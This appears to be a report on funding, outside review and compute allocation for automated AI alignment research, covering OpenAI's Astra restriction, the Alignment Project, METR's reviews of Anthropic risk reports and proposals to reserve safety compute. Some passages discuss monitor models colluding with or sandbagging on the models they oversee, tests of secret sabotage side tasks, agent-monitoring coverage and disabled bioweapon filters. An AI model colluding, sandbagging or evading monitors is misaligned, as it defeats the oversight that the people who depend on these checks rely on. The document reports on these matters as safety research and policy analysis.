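A company that slows down can use the freed chips for something else. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

These percentages are enough to work out how large each group was. Write *A* for the chips that Astra-class models had before the restriction and *B* for the chips that other models had. The increase in *B* was 85 percent of the decrease in *A*, so

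$$0.172B = 0.85 \times 0.592A, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad B \approx 2.9A$$

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the chips. If the total before the restriction was 100 units, the change was as follows.

| Reinforcement learning on | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| All models | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

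OpenAI cut the restricted models' share by more than half, but the total fell by only about 2 percent. The data cover only reinforcement learning in a single week, and other work might have grown anyway as teams recovered from the July shutdown. But OpenAI has anecdotal reports of researchers finding new uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra, so this shift is probably the main explanation.

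The July shutdown had a different effect because it closed a service used to train many models. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. A restriction on one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research as a whole, even if it makes that model much safer to work on. The August restriction was meant to keep Astra in secure environments, so the continued work on other models did not mean it had failed.

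OpenAI did not report how much of the extra compute for other models went to alignment research. Safety work may even have lost some chips. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for Astra-class models went to testing security and safety improvements, so the 59.2 percent drop cut into compute that had recently been used mainly for such tests. The tests may simply have finished, but the figures don't show whether they did.

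The extra 12.8 units in the table are about an eighth of all the chips in these workloads, which would be a large addition for most alignment teams. To use them at a week's notice, a team would need experiments ready to run, a secure place to run them, and priority over the next capability project for the chips. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority for secure environments but described no similar priority for the freed chips. Some recent proposals would reserve these chips for safety research. Without such a rule, OpenAI expects compute to "naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise".

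## The Alignment Project: public and charitable money outside the laboratories

Most researchers outside the AI companies depend on grants, and they have no spare chips to reassign when a training run stops. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other partners include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charitable funders and two British research agencies.

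### Sixty projects

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and had experts review the full proposals. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that AISI funded 60 projects in eight countries, which means about one application in 13 succeeded.

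Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. AISI could also offer cloud computing, credits for using AI models, and one of its alignment researchers to discuss ideas with throughout the project. Amazon had promised free cloud credits at the launch, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, the company's money paid for more of the projects AISI had already vetted and gave OpenAI no influence over the selection. This matters because a company that picked the projects could avoid research likely to embarrass it.

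UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals. One is to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and the other is to design systems that don't try. AISI broke these down into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that a mathematician or a psychologist could find one to work on. The fund was for alignment research in general and did not require projects to involve automation.

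Some of the projects are very different from what AI companies usually do. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour should be easier to predict. Bowkis and colleagues worry about bodies of research in which every paper depends on the same assumption. Funding people from several disciplines is a reasonable way to get evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption.

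In February AISI expected to open a second round in the summer, but according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. Its Challenge Fund, described in UK AISI's *We are now the AI Security Institute*, offers up to £200,000 per project for work on AI safety and security.

Several people behind the Alignment Project left around this time to found Resolution. They include Geoffrey Irving, who gives family reasons for leaving in *Reflections on AISI*, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who led the fund's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Their departure may have contributed to the change of plan. An economist considering a move into alignment research has less reason to make it if nobody knows when the next funding round will open.

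### What £27 million buys

Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research* gives OpenAI's contribution as $7.5 million, or £5.6 million. At that exchange rate, about $1.34 to the pound, the whole fund is worth about $36.2 million.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At that rate, the Alignment Project could pay for about 60 researcher-years of AI use, with nothing left for salaries. The average grant would cover one researcher's AI use for a year. But the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost only $18,000, and the fund could pay for about 2,000 such runs.

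| What the money pays for | Cost of each | Number the fund could buy |
|---|---|---|
| A year of AI use at OpenAI's October rate | $600,000 | 60 |
| A year of AI use at OpenAI's mid-August rate | $150,000 | 240 |
| An experiment like Anthropic's, agents only | $18,000 | 2,000 |
| The same experiment with 300 hours of human work at $150 an hour | $63,000 | 570 |

The 300 hours are a guess at the time people need to build the datasets and check the winning methods. The first two rows are less alarming than they look, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and its researchers may use AI wastefully when it costs them nothing. Still, their use quadrupled in about two months. A funder that based its grants on company researchers' use in August would have provided far too little to match it by October.

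Small experiments are therefore well within reach of outside groups, and some can get the computing free. The Center for AI Safety offers safety researchers a shared cluster of 80 A100 chips (*Compute Cluster*). In Anthropic's ten-failures experiment, five agents worked in parallel and each training run used one chip, so the cluster might train models for 16 such teams at once, if these older chips are fast enough. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in training credits for safety research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

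Larger grants would not remove the other limits, because outside alignment researchers also need permission to use companies' production training systems and unreleased models, which no grant can give them. Resolution notes that companies may refuse to share their strongest models with groups that lack good security, and may be unable to share them at all if someone else has a say in who gets access. Researchers could in principle buy large training runs from a cloud provider, but not with grants of this size.

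The gap between alignment researchers inside and outside the AI companies could widen. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be released safely. If the companies keep those models to themselves, progress in AI will help their own alignment researchers long before it helps anyone else. Outside groups would then have to study the problems of the strongest models using weaker ones, and hope the results carry over.

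### Larger grants, and where the money comes from

Other funders have since given much more. In July 2026 Resolution received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Automation is central to Resolution's plans, so this is the clearest case of large-scale funding for automated alignment research outside the companies. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The guaranteed part includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

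The money is over four times the size of the Alignment Project, but it could be spent quickly. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Sixty researchers at $300,000 a year each, plus AI use at the OpenAI rate, would cost $54 million a year. At that rate, the guaranteed money would last two years and the full grant three. Resolution rules out large training runs, and its founders are already preparing to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100–150 million if their methods work.

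Governments have also made a bigger commitment to a single organisation. In September Canada and Germany promised Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, up to C$300 million, or over US$200 million (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada. The money is for developing a new kind of AI, so at most part of it counts as funding for automated alignment research. But a grant of £450,000 can't provide computing under a government's control.

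Other offers are smaller or have no published total. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about as much as the Alignment Project divided among 60 teams. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious safety projects. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, compute and office space in San Francisco and Berlin to projects that rely heavily on AI.

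Much of the money expected next comes from the AI industry itself. Stan reported in September that it was waiting for AI companies to list on the stock market, which Anthropic has since done. Safety researchers may soon have more money than ever, but a fall in AI share prices could take it away. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on the draft got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that such a fall might not matter much, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI had stalled. Even so, a non-profit that had to dismiss its researchers would struggle to rehire them if progress resumed.

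Government money depends less on share prices than charitable money does, but it can also stop, as the Alignment Project's missing second round shows. A mix of the two is probably safer than either alone.

Money also doesn't create experienced researchers. Resolution says one bottleneck to spending safety funding is the shortage of people who could help found new organisations, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. It doesn't plan to train people who still need a lot of mentoring. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that plenty of people want to do this work, so there may be a good case for paying experienced researchers to supervise them.

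### Automating a procedure or automating research

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn suggests how to spend money on automation before AI can do research by itself. He distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people have designed, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas.

| Stage | Pipeline automation | Research automation |
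|---|---|---|
| Early | AI follows a simple procedure based on human expertise | AI helps with small tasks, such as extending a list of examples |
| Middle | AI follows more complicated procedures and draws on more expert knowledge | AI completes clearly defined projects of up to four hours, but its ideas are unreliable |
| Late | AI does most of the narrow conceptual work, and people steer and check results | AI runs projects for months, even vaguely defined ones, with ideas as good as a top researcher's |

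When he wrote the post in early 2025, Hobbhahn thought many pipelines were ready for automation but was much more sceptical about automating research. One of his examples is using a new model to monitor another model. Before the new model comes out, a team prepares tests of whether it would collude with the model it monitors and whether it deliberately underperforms to hide its abilities. The team also builds tools that attack the monitoring system to find its weaknesses. When the new model arrives, the team runs the tests and, if the model passes, starts using it as a monitor the same day.

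Hobbhahn expects later AI systems to make almost all of these tools obsolete. He wants to build them anyway, because each model could then help make its successor safer without months of preparation. Researchers also need a way to detect whether a model recognises tests before they rely on any other result. Some things will stay slow however clever AI becomes, such as improving a data centre's physical security, changing an organisation's habits, or persuading a company to give up scarce compute.

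Events since then mostly support him. Anthropic's automated audits are a pipeline in this sense, and the company reuses them on successive models. OpenAI's July shutdown illustrates the consequences of building secure environments late. Agents also now do a good deal of research on clearly defined problems like the ten failures, though not yet on open-ended questions.

Moving early carries a risk, though. A reader of the post warned that automating experimental work before the theory is ready may produce AI that improves itself without any framework that could keep it safe. Tools for running experiments are also useful for capability research, so a funder has to consider who else will use them.

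Hobbhahn also sketches a $2.5 million budget for an organisation that automates a single safety idea, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for compute during development and $400,000 for a final series of runs. Each run would cost twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If safety improved predictably as the runs grew, the funder would pay for larger ones. Otherwise it would close the organisation or try again. This is a sensible way to fund uncertain work, because the expensive runs happen only after cheaper ones succeed. The Alignment Project's usual maximum grant of £1 million would have covered about half of one organisation's budget, and the entire fund could have paid for 14 such organisations.

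### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

In October 2026, Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to resign from the leading AI companies in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that he had put off facing the dangers of his own work for years because he wanted to keep doing it. He argued that safety work at the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. LawZero has no shareholders, and Bengio wrote that it and similar groups lack time and people.

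Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, but others with less to gain have reached similar conclusions. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. He moved to METR because he doubts politicians will restrain AI development while only the companies can see what is happening. Resolution's founders stayed outside the companies partly because they "might need to yell" if they find alignment is very hard. They also think the companies' safety teams have converged on too few approaches, and that a newcomer with a different idea would soon be drawn into urgent work on the next model. Even Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed Resolution's independence in his newsletter Import AI (2026) because it leaves the group free to raise the alarm.

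One reason to stay at a laboratory is that insiders, as Bengio concedes, have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. They can study a model months before its release and try a method in the training system that will produce the next one. Benton says his former colleagues also fear that less conscientious people would replace them. People who stay aren't always complacent. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the race, key staff who remained there publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

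One reader of Hobbhahn's post had already argued that anyone who wanted to automate safety research should probably join a company first, since progress depends on the best models and plenty of compute. Another replied that publicly available models were good enough, and that the real obstacle was building the software around them, which could take over two years. Such software could also serve many small groups that the companies would never help. Arcadia Impact's runs with public Claude models show that the second reader was right about small experiments, but the first is still right about anything that has to work in production.

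The example of OpenAI's Superalignment team gives some support to each side. The team did not get the compute it wanted despite being inside the company, but Leike still chose to continue the work at another AI company.

The effect of leaving a lab depends on what a researcher does. A theorist loses fairly little, and someone who writes benchmarks or reviews safety claims may do more good without an employer to please. A specialist in production training would lose most of what makes the work possible. If many people took Bengio's advice at once, the outside groups might not have enough jobs for them, since Resolution plans for at most 80 staff in two years.

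This choice would be easier if researchers could leave the companies and still use their best models. Resolution hopes good security will persuade the companies to give it access. It can spread the cost of that security over many projects, which a team with a £450,000 grant cannot do.

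## Outside review of the laboratories' evidence

Resolution wants access to the companies' models. The research group METR has had access to the evidence behind a company's safety claims, which outsiders rarely see. In 2026 it reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic estimates how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

Automated alignment research needs outside review because many of its most important results will come from inside the companies. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its trial on Claude Sonnet 4. A company that says its agents have made a new model safer usually also wants to sell that model. The public can't tell whether such a result holds unless someone without a stake in it has examined the evidence.

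### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considered whether the company's most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It rated the risk "very low", mainly because the model was not close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development.

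Anthropic's tests gave this conclusion little support. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of research problems. On another set, it scored 0.613, and a score below 0.6 would have shown that it did not match an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported that none of them thought it more likely than not that better tools could, within three months, make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher.

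METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent. Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.

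The wording may also have influenced the answers, because the survey asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". More generally, METR's own controlled trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR also objected to the reasoning, because a model that can't fully automate AI research could still speed it up enormously, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people choose the direction. OpenAI and Anthropic now describe their own work in a similar way, so the February report had ruled out a more extreme situation than the one that was approaching.

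### What METR could see

For this review, Anthropic gave METR a private document with an internal review of the report, the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI progress. METR could also use material from its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March. That material included a draft review by an internal team that looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety arguments, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

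The answers were valuable. For instance, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out harmful side tasks were flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that a scan for training tasks that might reward power seeking had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, and that its staff then did a basic check of those tasks.

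METR still had to take a lot on trust. It saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, so it could not fully judge whether Anthropic had pressured them, though it had no reason to think so. It did not examine in depth whether AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It could also ask only about problems that it or Anthropic had thought of.

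In August Anthropic revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. Its February report had missed this. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". METR had not reviewed that part of the February report, but careful reading would probably not have revealed the problem, since Anthropic had not considered those platforms. A reviewer needs access to a company's systems, as well as its reports, to have much chance of finding such a gap.

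### Agreement with the rating but not the argument

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible account of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the rating.

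Public use provides this reassurance only for models that a company releases. By August, Anthropic had a model it did not plan to release, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best released model. Agents that do alignment research may increasingly run on models like this. When a company's own argument about such a model is weak, reviewers will have much less outside evidence to use.

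After the review, Anthropic agreed to correct its description of the survey. METR expected the revised report to state that one employee had never directly answered the question, and that the question concerned only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. These changes made the report more accurate but did not improve the survey. Anthropic had revised the sabotage report more thoroughly, so METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

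In March METR had also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 percent of its coding agents' activity, up from 10 percent. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages of the August report that describe a monitor that checks all responses with extended reasoning from most employees' use of the most common agent software. Other activity still gets much less coverage. Anthropic may have planned the expansion anyway, but outside review should produce changes like this.

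The review was also slow compared with the pace of model development. METR began its work on the automated-research section on 6 March and published the results on 8 May (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review did not cover.

### Just under twice as fast

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning and would reach it if automation made AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. By then, the company plans to have protections that include complete logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for problems.

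In the public version of its report, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. With so much uncertainty, 1.97 and 2 are practically the same, but a reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was safely below its threshold.

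METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a separate METR assessment found that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, goes further, arguing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

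Anthropic's evidence had improved since February. The August report included a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 percent of them, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. This test is better evidence than a survey because the problems have known answers. But it covers only tasks that can be graded, so it provides little evidence about fuzzy ones. Also, only someone with access to Anthropic's records can check whether 85 percent is a sensible level.

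### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started doing this with METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish.

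This is a major improvement on the earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto METR's March and May reviews, though it did not do so. Anthropic had the same right over a lighter review of the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as based solely on the internal version of the report.

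Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as it did with most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up. It said this information could help other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern, since competitors might learn how to double their own pace as Anthropic had. METR could at least reveal that redactions had occurred and describe in general terms what was missing. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's, and METR itself notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group with the same access could test that judgement without making the confidential information public.

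Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

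METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it simply approves what Anthropic writes. It publicly called the company's main evidence inadequate in May and questioned the company's position on the threshold in November. It has also agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the ratings were right or METR was too generous. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board can demand an outside review of a risk report, but they had not demanded one for the August report.

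The shortage of reviewers makes independence harder. People who understand a company's training system well enough to question it have often worked at one of the companies, like Benton, who left Anthropic for METR. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few candidates, so a waiting period before former employees review their old company would be more practical. METR has shown that one group can cover several companies, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot that became its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the same few people would then be reviewing most of the industry, and would probably miss the same things at each company.

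Stronger models could do some of the reading. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the section on misalignment. After 24 minutes, Claude judged the section largely faithful but said one part was more reassuring than the evidence justified. It also argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract description of an incident that had been completely redacted. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but published the report without addressing them in more detail.

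No human reviewer could search so much material in 24 minutes, so models can make up for part of the shortage. But Claude was reviewing claims about Claude models, as it pointed out, and may share their blind spots. Anthropic also decided what Claude could read and whether to act on its criticisms, and a more capable model would have been in the same position.

### Measuring whether safety keeps up

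In March 2026, researchers proposed metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, including one for whether progress on safety keeps up with progress on capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly published figures for AI research as a whole, which don't show this. If a company did in one year what used to take two years of capability research, but only what used to take 1.3 years of safety research, its overall figures would still show faster progress without revealing that safety had fallen behind.

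Reviewers will have difficulty finding a measure of safety progress they can trust. Benchmark scores can rise much faster than safety does. In Anthropic's ten-failures experiment, the best deception method did far better on its benchmarks than in a separate audit. A company that reported only the benchmark result would appear to be keeping up, even if it was not. Reviewers could avoid part of this problem by choosing new tests themselves and keeping them secret until the company had finished its work.

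Research inputs are easier to measure than results. METR has recommended that Anthropic report its spending on the various inputs to AI research and how efficiently it trains its models over time. If companies divided the spending figures between safety and capabilities, auditors could check the shares. However, a company could spend heavily on alignment research that makes no progress, so auditors would also need some test of results.

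### Public money and three proposals in Congress

Regular review needs funding. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has called for at least $84 million a year for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. That annual budget would be more than twice the Alignment Project's total funding. It would pay for 280 reviewers at $300,000 each, but only 93 if each also used as much AI, at list prices, as OpenAI's median researcher did in October. Reviewers examining the work of thousands of agents may well need that much AI. Even so, $84 million is small compared with the cost of developing the models, so the supply of qualified people will probably limit review more than money will.

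Public funding would make reviewers less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but it would not give them a right to see anything. Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would give the government more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, compares them as they stood in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and leave stronger state laws in place.

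| Proposal | What evaluators could examine | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models, through the new system of evaluations | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Models, including before release | Dangerous models, and the release of any advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Companies' work from the inside, through government evaluators placed there | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities above a set pace |

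Approval before release would not by itself cover a model like Model 2, which could do research inside a company for months without being released. The SAFE AI Act is the best suited of the three to automated research because evaluators working inside the company could examine such a model and the alignment research it produces. It would also expose more confidential information than the other two, so its evaluators would need strong security and strict rules against taking what they learn to a competitor.

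Government evaluators can be captured too, for example if they hope for a better-paid job at the company they inspect. Like any other reviewers of a safety assessment, they could find every study sound even though the conclusion is wrong. The power to block models helps only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous one. Without binding standards, the regulator might have to argue each case from scratch against a company that knows far more about the model.

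Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every 129 days, as Africa estimated in March, it would grow about 19-fold in that time. Voluntary arrangements can begin much sooner. Anthropic gave METR's staff access about a month after Amodei proposed it. A law could require companies to continue such arrangements while the government recruits its own evaluators.

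## Proposals to reserve computing power for safety research

Evaluators can judge a company's safety research, but they can't make the company do more of it. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026, most of the chips this freed went to other models, and no rule reserved any of them for alignment research. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would set aside computing power for safety research (safety compute), slow capability research, or both.

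The idea gained public support on 28 July with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop the most capable AI systems. The letter had 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

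The letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged no company could realistically do so alone, and that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording. The letter didn't describe the tools, so a group of forecasters spent the following week working out what they might be.

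### Seventy percent for customers

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, published *How to pace the US frontier* in early August. It presents four tentative options, roughly in order of how hard they would be to carry out.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | Companies could prepare training data for use after the pause |
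| Minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Safety research is hard to tell from capability research |
| Age limit on the models that do AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to decide which activity counts as AI research |
| Ceiling on risk | At most a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month | Assessors have to estimate that chance |

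Under the second option, a company could use the remaining 5 percent of its compute for capability research. The 70 percent would let it keep earning money from its existing models. Auditors with access similar to an employee's would check that the customers were real. A company could still get an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, so the AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data.

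These shares are far from current practice. Gan cites Anthropic figures in which paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 percent of compute spending, and safety received about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026. If all the remaining compute goes to research, safety gets about 4 percent of the total. A 25 percent minimum would be about six times that share.

### Publication instead of a definition

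Companies could meet a minimum for safety compute by relabelling other work as safety research, just as they could with a pledge like OpenAI's. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and code of everything they do with the reserved compute, so that regulators wouldn't have to distinguish safety research from capability research. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety non-profits.

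Requiring companies to publish what they find with reserved compute would reduce their incentive to use it for capability research. Suppose a training improvement costs $10 million to find, and is worth $50 million to a company that keeps it secret but only $5 million once competitors can copy it. The company would lose $5 million if it found the improvement with reserved compute and published it, but would gain $40 million if it used its own capability budget and kept the result secret. Auditors would then mostly have to check whether the company had published its work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

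The incentive isn't perfect, because the company with the most chips might still gain from publishing a discovery that only it can exploit. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. If the rule produced safety results without too much capability progress, the government could raise the minimum to 25 percent. With prior approval, companies could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would ensure that any capability advance was still published.

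This rule may make the research less relevant. A company that has to publish its code won't want to use its real production methods in the reserved experiments, because competitors would learn them. Companies might therefore run many experiments on small public models and very few like Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which needed Anthropic's production training system.

Published tests can also lose their value. If the hidden benchmarks in Anthropic's ten-failures experiment were public, future models could learn them in training. An exception for unused tests would solve this, as long as companies eventually released the tests.

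The AI Futures Project considers another version about as good as publication. Auditors would check privately that the reserved compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company's main models could gain from it. The regulator would adjust the minimum based on their findings. This version would let researchers use production methods freely, but it would need many more auditors who understood the research, and they are already scarce.

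### Publishing everything

A more radical proposal would open up capability research as well. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, anyone could see the training code and designs that a company's researchers see and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. A METR employee supports the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

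The post draws on METR's experience with its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR could only ask companies questions with an obvious connection to misalignment risk, so it couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. If all research were public, outsiders could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers at competing companies could point out violations immediately.

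The author concedes that this would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China, and expects a more limited system based on auditors. The August plan would make safety research public but leave the company's main training process secret, and METR most needed to ask about that process.

Agents would also publish far more research than people could read. Capability research may still be caught, because competitors would have a commercial reason to have their own agents search for useful discoveries. Nobody has a comparable incentive to look for mistaken safety claims. Compulsory publication would therefore probably be better at keeping capability research out of the reserved share than at improving the quality of the safety research.

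### How much a smaller share slows research

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what happens when a company moves compute into safety research. If *x* is the share for capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for customers, then

$$x + s + i = 1$$

In the starting allocation, capability research gets 50 percent of computing power, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. Any increase in safety's share therefore has to come from capability research or customers.

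The pace of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it uses. Compared with the starting share, the pace for the same model at the same date is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{x}{0.50}}$$

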